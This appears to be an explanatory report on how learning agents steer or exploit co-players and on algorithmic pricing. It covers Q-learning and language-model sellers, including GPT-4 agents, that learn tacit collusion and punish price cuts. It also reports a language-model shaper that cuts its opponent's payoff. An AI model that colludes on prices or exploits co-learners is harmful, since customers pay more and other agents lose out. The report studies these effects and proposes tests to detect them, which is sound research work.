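Garcia Segura and colleagues note that they tested one small model, in games with two possible moves and no conversation. They also didn't pair two shapers, so their experiment doesn't show whether exploitation would then turn into cooperation, as it did for Meulemans and colleagues.

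### Cooperation or exploitation?

The same training method can also produce cooperation. In the stag hunt, most pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare and averaged 1.30 each, but with a shaper both players earned 3.96. The shaper didn't need to value its partner's reward, because hunting stag together was also best for its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's objective by raising its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. They left the ordinary learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then earned 5.88, or about 3 under the original payoffs, and the learner earned 2.86. With the same bonus but no shaping, both players still defected.

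Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs did not work. The shaper cooperated while its opponent defected, because this gave a total of 4, compared with 2 if both defected. A shaper rewarded for the group's welfare can therefore be exploited by a co-player that isn't.

Exploitation may limit itself when co-players can resist it. People often refuse to cooperate with extortioners, and shapers can learn to cooperate with each other. But a company whose agent mostly deals with simple learning software would have less reason to stop exploiting it. The cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found also depended on a mixed training group, which a developer might not use.

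A result can also be hard to classify as exploitation or mutual gain. Meulemans and colleagues also tested their agents in a simplified version of Clean Up from Melting Pot. Their shapers got ordinary learners to do an unfairly large share of the cleaning, yet those learners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

### Tests that separate exploitation from mutual gain

To find out whether a high score comes from shaping, an evaluator should vary how the co-players learn. The test should include fixed policies such as tit-for-tat, agents that adapt within a game, and agents that update their policies between games. It should also vary the learners' learning rates and mix fast and slow learners in one population. A score that falls sharply when the learning rule or speed changes probably depends on steering one kind of learner.

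The evaluator should run the policy against a copy of itself twice, once with both fixed and once with both still learning, because two extortioners that earn 1 each when fixed may learn to cooperate otherwise. A copy may share the policy's conventions or mistakes, so the evaluator should also run the policy against a shaper that someone else trained by a different method. That match can reveal failures like LOLA's in Hawk-Dove, where each agent assumes that the other will give way.

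As in the tests of group welfare, the evaluator should report the co-players' payoffs, because the group's total can hide exploitation. In the language-model experiment, the shaper roughly doubled the total, from 2 to 4.06, while cutting its opponent's payoff from 1 to 0.10.

Whether the newcomer harms its co-players depends on which agent it replaces. A co-player who earns 1.91 against an extortioner would earn 1 against a constant defector and 3 against a tit-for-tat player.

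Evaluators can also measure how much the co-player could gain by changing its final policy. Against Press and Dyson's extortioner, it could gain nothing, since full cooperation is already its best response. The language model that earned 0.10 could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It may not have learned this because it had almost stopped defecting and so rarely observed the payoff from doing so. Better learning software could protect that model, but a co-player facing a fixed extortioner would need a different partner.

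## How do pricing algorithms respond to a new or deviating rival?

Many companies now let software set their prices. The software's profit depends on what rivals charge, and those rivals may use pricing software too. Pricing makes a good extended example because there is evidence from both simulations and a real market.

The main concern is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Competition authorities usually act only against explicit agreements, so it matters whether algorithms can learn tacit collusion by themselves.

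### A simulated market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two learning algorithms in a simulated market. They sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. If they charge p1 and p2, the first seller's sales are:

sales = e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1]

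A seller that cuts its price attracts customers from its rival and people who would otherwise buy nothing. The 1 in the formula represents the option of buying nothing.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. The researchers place the algorithms' profit between these benchmarks:

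profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The algorithms use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in the long run. The estimates depend on what both sellers charged in the previous period, so each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry using the profit it just earned. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks a random one, with random picks becoming less frequent over time. The algorithms start with no information about the market and cannot communicate.

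Over 1,000 sessions, the average profit gain was 85 percent. But the algorithms learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle with mid-range settings.

### The forced-deviation test

Average profit doesn't explain why neither seller undercuts the other. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran a second test:

1. Train both algorithms until their policies stop changing.
2. Force one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, while the other follows its learned policy.
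3. Let both follow their learned policies again.
4. Record their prices, and compare the first seller's total profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

In one common outcome of training, both sellers charged 1.78. The table shows what happens if one of them then cuts its price to 1.58. The prices are averages from the experiment, and the profits are calculated from the sales formula.

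| Period | Price of the seller that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| The cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| One period later | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 |

The seller gains about 0.03 in the period of the cut and loses about 0.07 in the next. Prices then climb back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. When each period's profit is weighted 5 percent less than the previous period's, the cut lowers the seller's total profit by about 3 percent. Across all sessions, the rival's response made more than 95 percent of such cuts unprofitable.

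A seller that stays at 1.78 therefore has external regret, because 1.58 would have earned more against the rival's recorded prices. But it has no policy regret with respect to a one-period cut, because the cut would not have earned more once the rival's response is counted.

### Learned punishment or failure to explore?

Prices can also stay high simply because an algorithm stops experimenting before it discovers that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this happened in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning algorithms chose how much to produce. The algorithms held back output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past moves and so could not punish rivals. They held back more without memory than with it.

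A company would probably soon drop an algorithm that missed easy profits, but it has no such reason to drop one whose high prices are a best response to its rival.

A one-period gain from undercutting cannot settle the question, since undercutting pays under both explanations if the rival's price stays fixed. The forced-deviation test can, because it shows whether the rival's response removes the gain. Calvano and colleagues added two more checks:

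- They took away the algorithms' ability or incentive to punish. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse list of prices would produce by itself. When the algorithms gave the next period's profit only 35 percent of the weight of the current one, the gain fell to 16 percent.
- They calculated each algorithm's best response to its rival's final policy. In about half of the sessions, both algorithms were already playing a best response. On average, an algorithm could have earned only 0.2 percent more.

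After a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. This is additional evidence that prices were not simply drifting back to their usual level, because then they would not have fallen first.

These results are strong evidence of learned punishment in this market, but other algorithms may keep prices high for other reasons. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB. But when two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed near the highest allowed level. UCB learns only from its own profits, not from the rival's prices, so it cannot follow a rule such as "cut the price if the rival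 does". A forced-deviation test with learning switched on would show whether UCB keeps its prices high when a rival undercuts it.

### Trained algorithms with unfamiliar rivals

Calvano's algorithms had spent hundreds of thousands of periods with the same rival. When the researchers gave each one a new rival that had trained in another session, the average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. The algorithms could still learn but no longer tried random prices. Their profits recovered to somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

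Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a similar test but froze the policies. Average profits against a new rival fell to roughly the competitive level and stayed there however long the algorithms played. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the profit gain was 72 percent lower than in training. High prices returned if the algorithms could keep learning, but only after a long time.

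Profits fell because each pair had developed its own way of punishing price cuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs that had settled on the same high price but responded to the same cut with different sequences of prices. Because each algorithm has overfitted to the rival it trained with, pairing it with a new one can set off responses that never occurred in training, and the two may not return to a high price.

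In both studies, coordination is mostly specific to the pair of algorithms, but the conclusions differ on whether relearning is fast enough to matter. Calvano and colleagues plot the recovery over 40,000 periods. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, this would take almost five months, and they would earn less than before for part of that time.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high prices could survive a change of rival if each algorithm's only input was its own last price. They conclude that authorities should watch for companies that coordinate the design of their algorithms. But an algorithm that has stopped learning and does not receive its rival's price cannot respond to a price cut, so a rival could undercut it without being punished. Algorithms can therefore keep prices high with a new rival and still fail the forced-deviation test.

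A rival can also enter a market without replacing anyone. Calvano and colleagues trained algorithms in markets where one seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. This hindered coordination more than any other change they tried. The profit gain fell below 60 percent, and punishments were mild enough that many price cuts were profitable.

### Petrol stations in Germany

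Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for similar effects among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce adopting it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks.

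Two of the researchers summarise the results (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About 20 percent of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average, but margins did not rise at stations without a local rival.

The effect also depended on whether rivals adopted the algorithms. In a working-paper version, Assad and colleagues report that margins in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted, but rose by 28 percent when both did. In a later estimate covering markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. An evaluator who had studied only lone adopters would have found no effect on margins.

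After every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment of price cuts in Calvano's simulations. However, no experimenter imposed these cuts, so a shared cause, such as weak local demand, could have led several stations to lower their prices.

The study has other limits:

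- The researchers may have misclassified some stations, because a new manager or a new pricing rule could cause the same changes in behaviour.
- Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted. This works only if the brand's decision affects the station's margins through the software and not in some other way.
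- They could not see which software a station used. Rivals with the same supplier might coordinate through it, whereas rivals with different software would have to learn to coordinate.
- German stations must publish their prices, which makes it unusually easy for software to track rivals.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning algorithms pose in other markets.

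### Language models as sellers

Q-learning takes too long for most sellers to train in a live market, but language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. The agents saw the last 100 periods of prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote notes to themselves between periods. The researchers prompted them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

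Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt in 21 runs each. They repeated the goal of profit in one and pointed out in the other that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and total profits came close to monopoly levels with the first. They report that the results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market and when sellers use different algorithms.

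In the first of two tests for punishment, agents tended to lower their prices for several periods after a competitor did, by less each time. This is weaker evidence than a response to a forced deviation, because the price cuts arose during normal play and both agents may have been reacting to something else.

Second, they reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Its notes therefore affected what it charged, and notes about avoiding a price war are one reason for the high prices. This doesn't show that a price cut would have started a price war.

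### One model, two ways of using it

Bichler and colleagues found that the same language model can produce either high or competitive prices, depending on how the seller sets it up. They tested two set-ups in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. An *every-period agent* sees the full price history, including the rival's prices, and sets a price each period. A *summary agent* sees only a summary of its own results, and every 25 periods it chooses the probability of charging each price.

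The every-period agent kept prices high against a copy of itself, and customers received 15 percent of the total gains from trade. When two summary agents competed, prices fell close to cost and customers received 95 percent.

The summary agent still earned its owner 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, by undercutting them while they were learning. Algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle in markets with only standard algorithms, so this test covers only the newcomer's arrival. Bichler and colleagues note that they measured external regret, not policy regret, and that the agent might lose its advantage later.

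The every-period agent earned 63 percent of the profit in a run against one of these algorithms. But it earned only 29 percent against a faster algorithm that used its rival's prices to work out what every other price would have earned. The faster algorithm kept its price just below the agent's high price until the agent lowered its own.

The researchers also paired the every-period agent with a version of the summary agent that chose anew each period and could see the rival's prices. In the last 100 periods, the every-period agent always charged the maximum, even though the other agent undercut it slightly in a third of those periods and earned 66 percent of the profit. Prices thus stayed high without any punishment for undercutting. This was a single run of 300 periods, and Bichler and colleagues say they would need to test alternative policies, with rivals free to respond, before calling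 such a pattern an equilibrium.

### Alone, with a copy and with strangers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one language model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in all three situations. The experiments used the same sales formula as Calvano and colleagues, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each pairing of sellers.

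| Test of the patient agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Alone in the market | Within 1% of the monopoly price |
| With a copy of itself | 22% above the competitive price |
| With a smaller model from the same family | 21% above |
| With an agent told to care only about current profit | 10% above |
| With a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% above |
| With a frozen Q-learning algorithm | 2% above |

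Testing the agent alone shows that it can find a profitable price, but not how it responds to a rival. The test against a copy of itself suggests that it will keep prices high, while the tests against Q-learning agents suggest that it will price almost competitively. Each result is correct for the rivals used in that test. But a different rival does not always lower prices. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices ended almost as high as with two identical agents.

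Prices also fell to 7 percent above the competitive level when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices. A simple model of punishment explains why patience and information matter. Suppose that a price cut earns a seller an extra G for one period. If the rival detects the cut, both return to the competitive price for good, which costs the seller L in every later period. The cut does not pay if:

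δ ≥ G / (G + ρL)

Here δ is the weight the seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's, and ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut. At the monopoly price in Calvano's market, G is about 0.074 and L about 0.115. The seller therefore needs a δ of at least 0.39 if the rival detects every cut, and 0.87 if it detects one in ten. The patient agents had a δ of 0.95, so in theory they could have kept prices high with very little information. The fall to 7 percent suggests that they had trouble establishing a high price in the first place.

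Adding a third patient agent raised prices, which fell only when the group grew larger. Keppo and colleagues report that final prices were 36 percent above the competitive price with three patient agents, 11 percent above with four and only 3 percent above with five. However, they compared every group's prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same sales formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so the five agents' final price of 1.51 was still about 15 percent too high to be competitive.

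The prices in these experiments can also show which kind of agent would spread. The sales formula gives these approximate profits per period for the patient agent and the *myopic* one, which cares only about current profit. The figures for the mixed pair come from a single representative run:

| Profit of | Against patient | Against myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Myopic | 0.30 | 0.22 |

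When the two meet, the myopic agent earns 0.30 and the patient one 0.26, so a head-to-head contest would favour the myopic agent. But a patient newcomer can invade a myopic population, because the myopic agents earn only 0.22 against each other, while a myopic newcomer cannot invade a patient population, whose members earn 0.33 against each other. If companies copied whichever agent earned more, patient agents would become more common and meet each other more often. A test against strangers might then describe the market well when the patient agent first arrived, but the test with a copy, which produces higher prices, would become the better guide as the agent spread.
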